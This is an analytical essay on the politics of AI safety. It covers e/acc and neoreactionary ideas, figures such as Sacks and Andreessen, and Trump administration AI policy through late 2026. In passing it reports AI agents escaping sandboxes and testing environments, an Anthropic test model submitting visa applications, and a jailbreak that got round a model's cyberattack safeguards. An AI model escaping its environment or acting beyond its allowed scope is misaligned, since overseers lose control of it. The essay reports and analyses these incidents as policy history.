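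Writing as beff, Verdon explained the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. He started from physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside energy source can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy. Verdon inferred that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more useful energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. He treated evolution, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this. On this view, people who speed up technology are following what he called the "will of the universe".

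The word "exponentially" comes from a result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. For a process in surroundings at a fixed temperature T, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it runs exactly in reverse is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat it gives off and k is a constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore extremely unlikely to undo itself, which is why nobody sees ash turn back into wood. But the formula only compares a process with its own reverse. It does not show which of several futures is more likely, and it gives no reason to expect intelligent ones, since a forest fire also gives off a lot of heat.

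Even if the universe favored faster growth, people would not be obliged to promote it. One of Verdon's readers made this point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

Verdon used biology to argue against regulation. In his version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. He reasoned that regulators reduce variety and so slow progress. But natural selection improves a population by removing failures while other members survive, and there is only one human civilization to experiment on.

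Land's better argument was that officials cannot understand an economy well enough to steer it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued this long before Land did, and many ordinary conservatives and libertarians accept it.

Verdon credited Land in a footnote for treating capitalism as a form of intelligence. He also used the phrase "technocapital singularity", which Land had used in a 1994 lecture. He shared Land's indifference to whether intelligence stays biological, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that consciousness would have to move into machines to reach the stars.

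Verdon left out Land's bleakness. Land described a process that has no meaning and discards its human hosts, whereas Verdon wanted to preserve consciousness and spread it across the universe. Verdon also dismissed the fear that unconscious machines might replace conscious minds, arguing that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. He gave no evidence for this, although his hope of preserving consciousness depends on it.

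The notes don't discuss race or call for an end to democracy, and Verdon objected to top-down control partly because corruption at the top can ruin a whole system. That objection is hard to reconcile with Yarvin's belief in government by one man. But Verdon liked Balaji Srinivasan's plan for "network states", which would compete for residents much as Yarvin's small states would.

Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably never read the physics behind it. *What is up with e/acc*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, described most supporters as apolitical people who like new technology, think a rogue AI very unlikely and see a ban on AI as no better than a ban on penicillin. Another user disagreed and thought many of them, apparently including Verdon, hoped AI would replace humanity. Both groups oppose AI safety, but only people who want AI to replace humanity need Land's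 ideas to justify their position.

### The documented connections

Writers who blame neoreaction often list its links to powerful people without distinguishing good evidence from rumor. A connection is direct if the person's own words or the public record establishes it, reported if it depends on a journalist's or someone else's account, and alleged if nobody has given a source.

Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" directly from Land and credited him in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, as Citation Needed pointed out. The manifesto ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" of techno-optimism, which includes Land and has Beff Jezos at the top. Andreessen had certainly read Land, but he reversed his view of the machine. "The techno-capital machine works for us," Andreessen wrote, whereas Land thinks humanity works for the machine, and only for a while.

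The list is also mixed. Third Bit's *Technofascism* highlights F.T. Marinetti, the Italian futurist who glorified war and influenced Mussolini, but Andreessen also named Adam Smith, Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol and Brad DeLong, an economist who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury. Yarvin is not on the list. Andreessen reportedly called Land his "favorite philosopher" (Kritik Bakis). Andreessen remained interested in e/acc, and in August 2025 his firm posted a podcast in which he discussed its thermodynamic roots (Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*).

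Andreessen's firm and Thiel's Founders Fund both invested in Tlon, Yarvin's software company. The evidence that Yarvin influenced either man is weaker. *The New York Times* has reported that Andreessen cites Yarvin's political ideas with approval. In 2017 BuzzFeed published an email in which Yarvin boasted of "coaching" Thiel, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The New Yorker's reporter saw Thiel slip in through the back door of a Yarvin event in Los Angeles in February 2020. Third Bit alleges that Thiel paid for Yarvin's writing through a nonprofit, but gives no source.

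On a podcast in 2021, Vance named Yarvin while arguing that Trump should fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with loyalists. This is direct evidence that Yarvin influenced him on an important question. Michael Anton, a conservative essayist, interviewed Yarvin at length in 2021 about whether an "American Caesar" might take power, and became head of policy planning at the State Department in January 2025. Neither conversation is known for remarks about AI, and there is no sign that Anton shaped the administration's AI policy.

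The broadest claims about Land's influence have the least evidence behind them. In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's audience that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". Blaze Media repeats a *Financial Times* description of Land as an English magus whose influence casts a shadow over the Trump administration. When Compact asked Land that autumn how much influence he had in the technology industry, he said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He added that Trump's return had surprised him and made him rethink his ideas. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic came to hear him in San Francisco a few months later, but they might have been curious about his ideas without agreeing with them.

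The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* argues that Yarvin gave the tech right permission rather than new ideas. The documented connections fit that reading quite well. The connections to Yarvin are mostly about government, and the direct connection to Land is about technology but reverses his conclusion.

### Testing neoreaction against money, party and China

Financial interest, reaction against the Democrats and rivalry with China could each explain the hostility without neoreaction. Each explanation fits some of the five most important opponents of AI safety better than others.

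| | Neoreaction | Financial interest | Reaction against Democrats | Rivalry with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Partly | Strongly | Strongly | Partly |
| Sacks | No known tie, apart from friendship with Thiel | Strongly | Strongly | Partly |
| Krishnan | No known tie | Partly | Little evidence | Partly |
| Vance | On the civil service, not on AI | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Trump | No known tie | Mainly through donors | Strongly | Partly |

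Neoreaction does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, the people closest to it should be the most hostile to AI safety, and they should use its arguments. Yarvin, who founded it, thought AI safety researchers were wasting their talents, but Sacks, who has done more than almost anyone to turn the White House against them, has no known tie to the doctrine. The timing is also wrong for Andreessen, who kept backing Democrats for years after his firm invested in Yarvin's company in the early 2010s.

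The insults also sound unlike Land, because they are about money and manipulation. When an AI safety group offered a paid residency for video makers, Andreessen called the movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift", and Verdon accused it of building propaganda factories (Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*).

Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors, nonprofits and journalists resembles Yarvin's idea of the Cathedral, so neoreaction could have had an indirect influence. But Sacks could have picked up the idea almost anywhere on the right. American conservatives were accusing the press and the universities of serving a liberal elite long before Yarvin did. Vice President Spiro Agnew attacked the television networks in 1969, before Yarvin was born.

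People with no known tie to neoreaction have reached the same conclusions. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open models. Yann LeCun rejects the fear on technical grounds and is a frequent critic of Trump. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has complained that talk of doom puts people off investing in AI. Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047. Their reasons differ, but together they cover most of the tech right's case.

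Reaction against the Democrats explains Trump's opposition best, since he attacked Biden's order on AI over censorship. It explains Sacks less well, because he still opposed oversight when Trump was willing to consider it. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the Trump White House enough that officials considered checking the most advanced models before release. Sacks and industry leaders fought the plan. They warned that the proposed 90 days was an eternity in AI, and Trump watered the plan down, according to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, is at least as hostile to Democrats as Sacks is, but he wants AI regulated.

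Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" that September, in a phone call that Huang took on stage at a summit run by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Trump has also used the word for climate change and for the investigation into his links with Russia. It is his usual word for claims he associates with his opponents, so he can use it without having a theory of AI.

Rivalry with China should lead people to oppose rules that slow American companies and to support measures that slow Chinese ones. Vance fits this pattern well. He told Ross Douthat in May 2025 that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Sacks also treats China as the overriding threat, but he has defended selling American AI chips to China, arguing that Chinese companies should depend on American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China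 its H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed, and claimed a quarter of the proceeds for the government. Anthropic wanted tighter limits. If beating China were Sacks's main aim, he and Anthropic would have had important common ground. Their quarrel suggests that he cares at least as much about keeping regulators away from American companies as about beating China.

Land wants the rivalry to continue more than he wants America to win. He told Lê that if China dominated the world without competition, its rulers would probably bring capitalism back under control.

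The remaining explanation is money, which fits Andreessen and Sacks best. In Citation Needed, Molly White made this argument about both e/acc and effective altruism, noting how often the right thing to do under Silicon Valley's philosophies is whatever makes their followers rich. Verdon sells hardware for AI, and Huang sells most of the chips. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are a problem for this explanation, because they have even more at stake in AI and have warned about it for years. Sacks would reply that they profit from the warnings. But if money can explain both alarm and reassurance, knowing that someone is rich from AI doesn't help predict which they will express.

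Financial interest does better at predicting which rules people will fight. Investors in many young companies have good reason to resist anything that delays a product, including a 90-day review, no matter who proposes it. Basu reports that Sacks has also endorsed a campaign worth more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections, meant to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. The campaign gives politicians with no AI investments a financial reason to agree with him.

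Krishnan is the hardest of the five to explain. He was a partner at Andreessen's firm, so financial interest could partly explain his position, but he had friendly contact with AI safety researchers as late as 2023. In August 2025 he called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction. Nationalists attacked his appointment because he had supported easier immigration for skilled workers, which suggests he is not on the far right. He may simply think the predictions were wrong.

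## What has the Trump administration done about AI safety?

In its first year, the Trump administration repealed the main federal rule on the safety of advanced AI and tried to stop the states from writing their own. In its second year, it rebuilt part of what it had removed, after a new model from Anthropic proved alarmingly good at finding security flaws in software. The rebuilt version relies mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation, uses secret methods, and deals much more with cyberattacks than with AI escaping human control. Trump and some of his officials kept deriding AI safety even as agencies tested models for dangerous abilities.

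### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump canceled Biden's order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also gave Sacks and two other White House advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving that dominance.

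Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI ended the requirement to report safety tests on the most powerful models. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with accounts that the reports took little work.

The immediate loss to safety was probably modest. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and agencies had already written most of the studies and guidelines that Biden wanted. The leading companies also kept publishing test results voluntarily. But federal officials had lost their clearest power to make a company disclose its test results, which would matter if a company wanted to hide them.

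### Paris and the renamed institute

Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025 was the new administration's best-known statement on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of the first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023. He also warned European governments that strict rules could kill the industry.

The vice president's speech changed no law, but the United States and Britain also refused to sign the summit's closing declaration, which about sixty countries signed, including China. The declaration was not binding, so the refusal had little direct effect. But at the previous summit, in Seoul, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish safety policies for their most powerful models, and the vice president made such promises harder to get by mocking AI safety.

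The government's AI testing office, the AI Safety Institute, fared better than the speech suggested. Biden's Commerce Department set it up in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Its director left in February 2025, and many people in AI safety expected Trump to close it.

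Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But most of the institute's work continued under the new name. The center's instructions were to keep making voluntary agreements with companies and testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also added some nationalist duties, including checking Chinese models for hidden flaws and resisting foreign rules on American companies.

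### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump had ordered came out in July 2025. It identified nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Most of them would help companies build data centers, sell American AI abroad or escape regulation. The plan also called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

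Parts of the administration's AI Action Plan resemble what an AI safety nonprofit might write. The plan says that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this is a problem for military use. It recommends federal research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems. It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to examine the most powerful models for national security risks, and for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

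These were recommendations without funding. On the same day, Trump signed a binding order against what he called woke AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as keeping "ideological biases or social agendas" out of the models that federal agencies use. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that governments would dictate what AI could say. The administration he supported did so in a mild form, since the order covered only what the government buys.

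### The fight over state laws

With no federal rule left, the states became the main source of binding law on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters in the Senate tried to require states to accept the ban in order to receive federal broadband money, and then negotiated over a shorter version. The talks collapsed, partly because of Republican opposition, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill failed later that year.

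Trump then tried to do by order what Congress would not do by law. On December 11, 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published five days later. Lawyers call the overriding of state law by federal law preemption, and Trump went about it indirectly, in several ways:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered too onerous, and states on the list could lose some of their broadband money.
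- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would look for ways to displace state rules under powers they already had.
- Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, would draft a national law for Congress. They were to leave alone state laws on child safety, among others.

In the order, Trump criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name, but he also asked officials to look for laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. These could include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws closest to the AI safety movement, because both rely heavily on disclosure.

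The order was weaker than it sounded, because a president cannot cancel a state law without Congress or a court. The task force could argue that a state may not regulate business in other states, but the Supreme Court had narrowed that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even if the pigs came from another state. States could also contest the threat to withhold broadband money, since Congress had not made that money depend on AI policy. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

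Preemption is a reasonable idea, since fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and many AI safety advocates would accept a strong national law in place of state laws. But Trump's order targeted the state laws before any national standard existed, so a quick victory in court would have left nothing in their place.

### Mythos and the June order

The administration's approach changed in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. In April, Anthropic gave it to selected companies so they could fix their products before hackers had similar tools. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished, Microsoft used the model that month to find 90 critical and 141 important bugs in one product, SharePoint. Microsoft managers told engineers to assume that the rest of the world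 would catch up by May 31.

Officials could check this danger for themselves. The bugs were in software that governments use, and officials could see that foreign spies would want such a tool without accepting any theory about superhuman AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that the release of Mythos had "changed all of those conversations" in an administration that had generally liked what AI companies were doing.

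The first result was a draft order for the 90-day review that Sacks and industry leaders fought in May. Trump put off signing it, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which cut the review period to 30 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. The shorter period was therefore probably much of what the objectors won. Defense One headlined its report *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

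The reviews begin with classified tests, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days. Under the order, the 30 days run back from when the developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release date that news reports usually used. The government helps choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the defenses of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

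Developers can decline to take part. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order includes no test of whether a model would help with biological weapons or resist human control.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", the Eastern Mirror reported. He was right that the administration was returning to an earlier approach, but Biden's order required companies to submit reports, not models. Trump asks companies to provide the models themselves, which would tell the government much more, but participation is voluntary. The closer precedent is the testing that Biden's institute did under voluntary agreements with companies.

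The new program also seems likely to favor large companies, which was Andreessen's complaint about Biden. The White House briefed the leading developers on it that summer but did not plan to publish it. Techdirt, drawing on reporting by Axios, noted that smaller startups and outside researchers did not know which models it covered or how the government would test them. Open models were reportedly exempt. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter rules that would secure their lead, and had privately argued for the value of open models. The exemption suggests that the White House listened to them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help people train a model to hide that ability, but there is much less reason to keep startups from finding out whether the rules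 apply to them.

### The eighteen-day shutdown

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. They also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

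Techdirt's June 29 headline that Trump was "shutting down AI" almost certainly refers to this action, since the controls were still in force then. The phrase is an exaggeration, because the order covered only two Anthropic models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the company's other models remained available. But the firm also called the order the first known use of export controls for such a purpose. The research company Gartner said that no government had previously cut customers off from an AI model they were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

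The officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could also find. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes this reply and raises the question of whether the order was retaliation, since the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, so outsiders could not tell who was right about the danger.

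Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the models. According to Fortune, he wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick used AI safety researchers' word to mean something like loyalty to the United States.

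Critics quoted by Axios said the episode amounted to licensing. In his June 2 order, Trump had written only that the new review program created no power to demand licenses. That did not rule out licensing, because the Commerce Department already had such a power under export law. It is unclear whether that power covers this case. Political Wire's *Trump's Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the department could try the same thing on ChatGPT and Gemini if nobody challenged it.

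The shutdown showed that the government could take a dangerous model offline within hours, which an AI safety advocate might welcome, but the government had announced no standard that Anthropic could have met. The shutdown also undermined the administration's aim of having the world run on American AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited it as a reason never to depend on a single supplier. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses, though he doubted any country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to worry the White House.

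### The accord and "super intelligence"

By September 2026, OpenAI's sandbox escape and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made loss of control a national political issue. In mid-September, Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax. About two weeks later, he brought technology executives to the White House, where some signed a one-page safety accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined.

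The accord has no penalties and no timeline, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A pledge can still be useful if outsiders can check whether the companies keep it, as AI safety groups have tried to do with the promises made in Seoul, but that is hard when the pledge sets no dates.

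On the same day, September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which is separate from the accord and has almost nothing to do with safety. Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in everything from websites to policy papers. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The new term has the same definition as the old one under federal law, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

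By that definition, a spam filter is a super intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that Bostrom popularized "superintelligence" as a word for a mind that greatly surpasses human beings in almost every field. AI safety advocates who want a treaty on superintelligence now have to explain that they don't mean what the government means. Nothing suggests that Trump intended this, and he seems to have just liked the name. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He did not say what would happen to them, and his order applies only to federal agencies.

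The order could eventually have legal effects, because Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt. A week before the order, Kratsios described American work on testing models and on cybersecurity to the United Nations Security Council, but argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, a few days after promising to appoint a single "AI czar". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was for many years the managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. All four report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff.

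The force has no budget and no authority from Congress, so it cannot fine a company or give it orders. But its members have powers of their own. Stan reports that Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their testing environments. A company that ignores a request from the force may therefore be ignoring the regulator investigating it.

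At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the meeting did not discuss new rules, and without them companies have no legal duty to report to the force.

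California already imposes such a duty. Under SB 53, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek fines from those that don't. The force is asking companies to do nearly the same thing voluntarily for the federal government. Ten months earlier, Trump had ordered officials to look for ways to overturn laws like SB 53.

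The force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One part will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, another will cover biosecurity, and the third will cover "model control and accountability", the subject AI safety researchers have worried about longest. The request is notable because the president had just dismissed the whole concern. The report's value will depend on who writes it. If the president's council on science and technology does, Sacks and Andreessen, who have both dismissed the danger, will have a say in it. So will Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, another host of Sacks's podcast. They know the industry well, but several of them have a financial stake in it.

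### A request to stop

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. On December 5, the two companies announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the government first and restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

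The request was the closest any part of the administration had come to what the 2023 pause letter called for. It reportedly concerned one line of research, not the training of stronger models, and the NSA has its own interest in knowing about broken codes before anyone else. Even so, the administration was now asking American laboratories to hold back while China worked on the same technology, although its vice president had mocked AI safety in Paris.

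### How much survived?

Biden's program and the wider AI safety agenda fared differently from one part to the next.

| Part of the agenda | What the administration did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on safety tests | Repealed them in January 2025 | Voluntary access to models with strong hacking skills |
| Federal testing of models | Renamed the institute, then gave the NSA charge of cyber tests | Continues, with an important part classified |
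| State safety laws | Sought a ban in Congress, then ordered lawsuits | The order could not override them by itself |
| Research on keeping control of AI | Recommended it in the Action Plan | A report commissioned, with no rules attached |
| International rules | Refused to sign in Paris and argued against new bodies at the UN | No American support |

Of the AI safety measures, testing survived best, and Mythos brought it to the attention of much more powerful officials than it had under Biden. Legal duties on developers fared worst. Loss of control, the AI safety movement's main concern, got a few lines in a plan and a third of a report. Officials acted quickly on hacking because they could measure it and already had agencies responsible for preventing it, but no federal agency is responsible for preventing an AI from disobeying its makers.

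Sacks pushed hardest against oversight, first inside the White House and then as an outside adviser who could still reach Trump directly. Vance and Kratsios argued publicly for the same approach. Most of the pressure for oversight came from national security and cybersecurity officials, who grew alarmed about Mythos and its successors. They have gained influence since Sacks left his post in March 2026. The June order lets the director of the NSA decide which models to cover and requires only that Kratsios be consulted. In September, Basu reported that Chamath Palihapitiya, Sacks's podcast co-host, was among those suggested for AI czar, but Trump put his intelligence chief in charge instead.

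Lutnick does not fit either camp. In June 2025 he complained that people used national security as a cover for regulation, and a year later his department cited national security when it forced Anthropic's models offline. At least once, Trump has sided with whoever reached him last, when he shelved the May order after calls from technology executives. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended Trump's habit of listening to such executives, telling Basu that it had helped widen the American lead.

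The administration sided with the investors against binding AI companies with general rules, but with the security officials in favor of examining the companies' models. This outcome is awkward for the investors. Under Biden's order, a developer knew the reporting threshold and what it had to report. Anthropic had no such notice in June 2026, when it received a letter from the Commerce Department on a Friday and two of its products were unavailable by the weekend.

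## Why did Anthropic and effective altruism become targets?

Anthropic's conflict with the administration began in October 2025 with an argument over a California law, eight months before the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June 2026. Early in 2026 the conflict became a fight over a military contract, and by September officials were attacking effective altruism by name as an un-American ideology. Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism, but so do people and companies that the administration treated much better. Anthropic's treatment had more to do with what the company said and refused to do than with its philosophy.

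### The argument of October 2025

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, set off the dispute with a speech that he published in his newsletter on October 13. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, wrote that he was frightened because something very complicated was going on inside AI systems that nobody could fully explain or predict. His argument did not depend on whether the systems are conscious. The next day Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture. He was answering a post in which Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

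Clark had been talking about the nature of AI, and Sacks replied with a complaint about state laws. The likely reason, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, was California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill before it passed. OpenAI said afterward that it could "live with it". Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. He said the company would have preferred a national law and had backed the state bill because Congress was slow.

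Krishnan shifted the argument from the law to the people behind it. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reports that Krishnan described effective altruists and the AI safety lobby as traditional allies of the left who were angry about losing influence. Krishnan also accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

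Krishnan was right about most effective altruists' politics. A 2024 survey cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) found that about 70% of them lean left. But they had much less power over the left than he implied, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had shown.

The argument then became openly partisan. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, but he also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to develop AI responsibly. Sacks ignored the point about AI and called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Musk, whose company Hoffman had not included, endorsed Sacks's reply.

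Dario Amodei tried to calm things down with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (October 21, 2025). He said he strongly agreed with Vance that the country should maximize AI's helpful uses and minimize its harmful ones, and he wanted AI's effects on society to be "a matter of policy over politics". He also promised that Anthropic's models were not politically biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains that he was responding to Sacks, who had accused the company of making "woke AI".

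Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, and he said the company had chosen to present itself as a foe of the administration. He had some evidence for the second claim, since Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Anthropic had fought the proposed ban on state AI laws and criticized the administration's policy on selling chips to China.

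*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met officials and senators in Washington that December to repair the relationship. But he kept criticizing policies he thought dangerous. A month later, he said that letting Nvidia export advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson later raised with Clark in an interview.

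### The Pentagon's terms

By then Anthropic was also negotiating with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The military had used Claude since 2024 and been satisfied with it. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in one of two lawsuits that followed.

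In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control. It already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence.

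Amodei gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He thought surveillance law was out of date because legislators wrote it before AI could easily assemble scattered information about people. Mass surveillance might therefore be legal, and a promise to obey the law would not rule it out.

The Pentagon replied that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights within the law. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

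If both sides were telling the truth, the two limits would not have immediately changed what the military did. The two sides were arguing about who would decide later. The Pentagon had a good general point, since a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on a supplier who might object halfway through. But these limits were fixed in advance, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

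On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new wording by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. It is odd to threaten both in the same meeting, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential, but the threats do not strictly contradict each other because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

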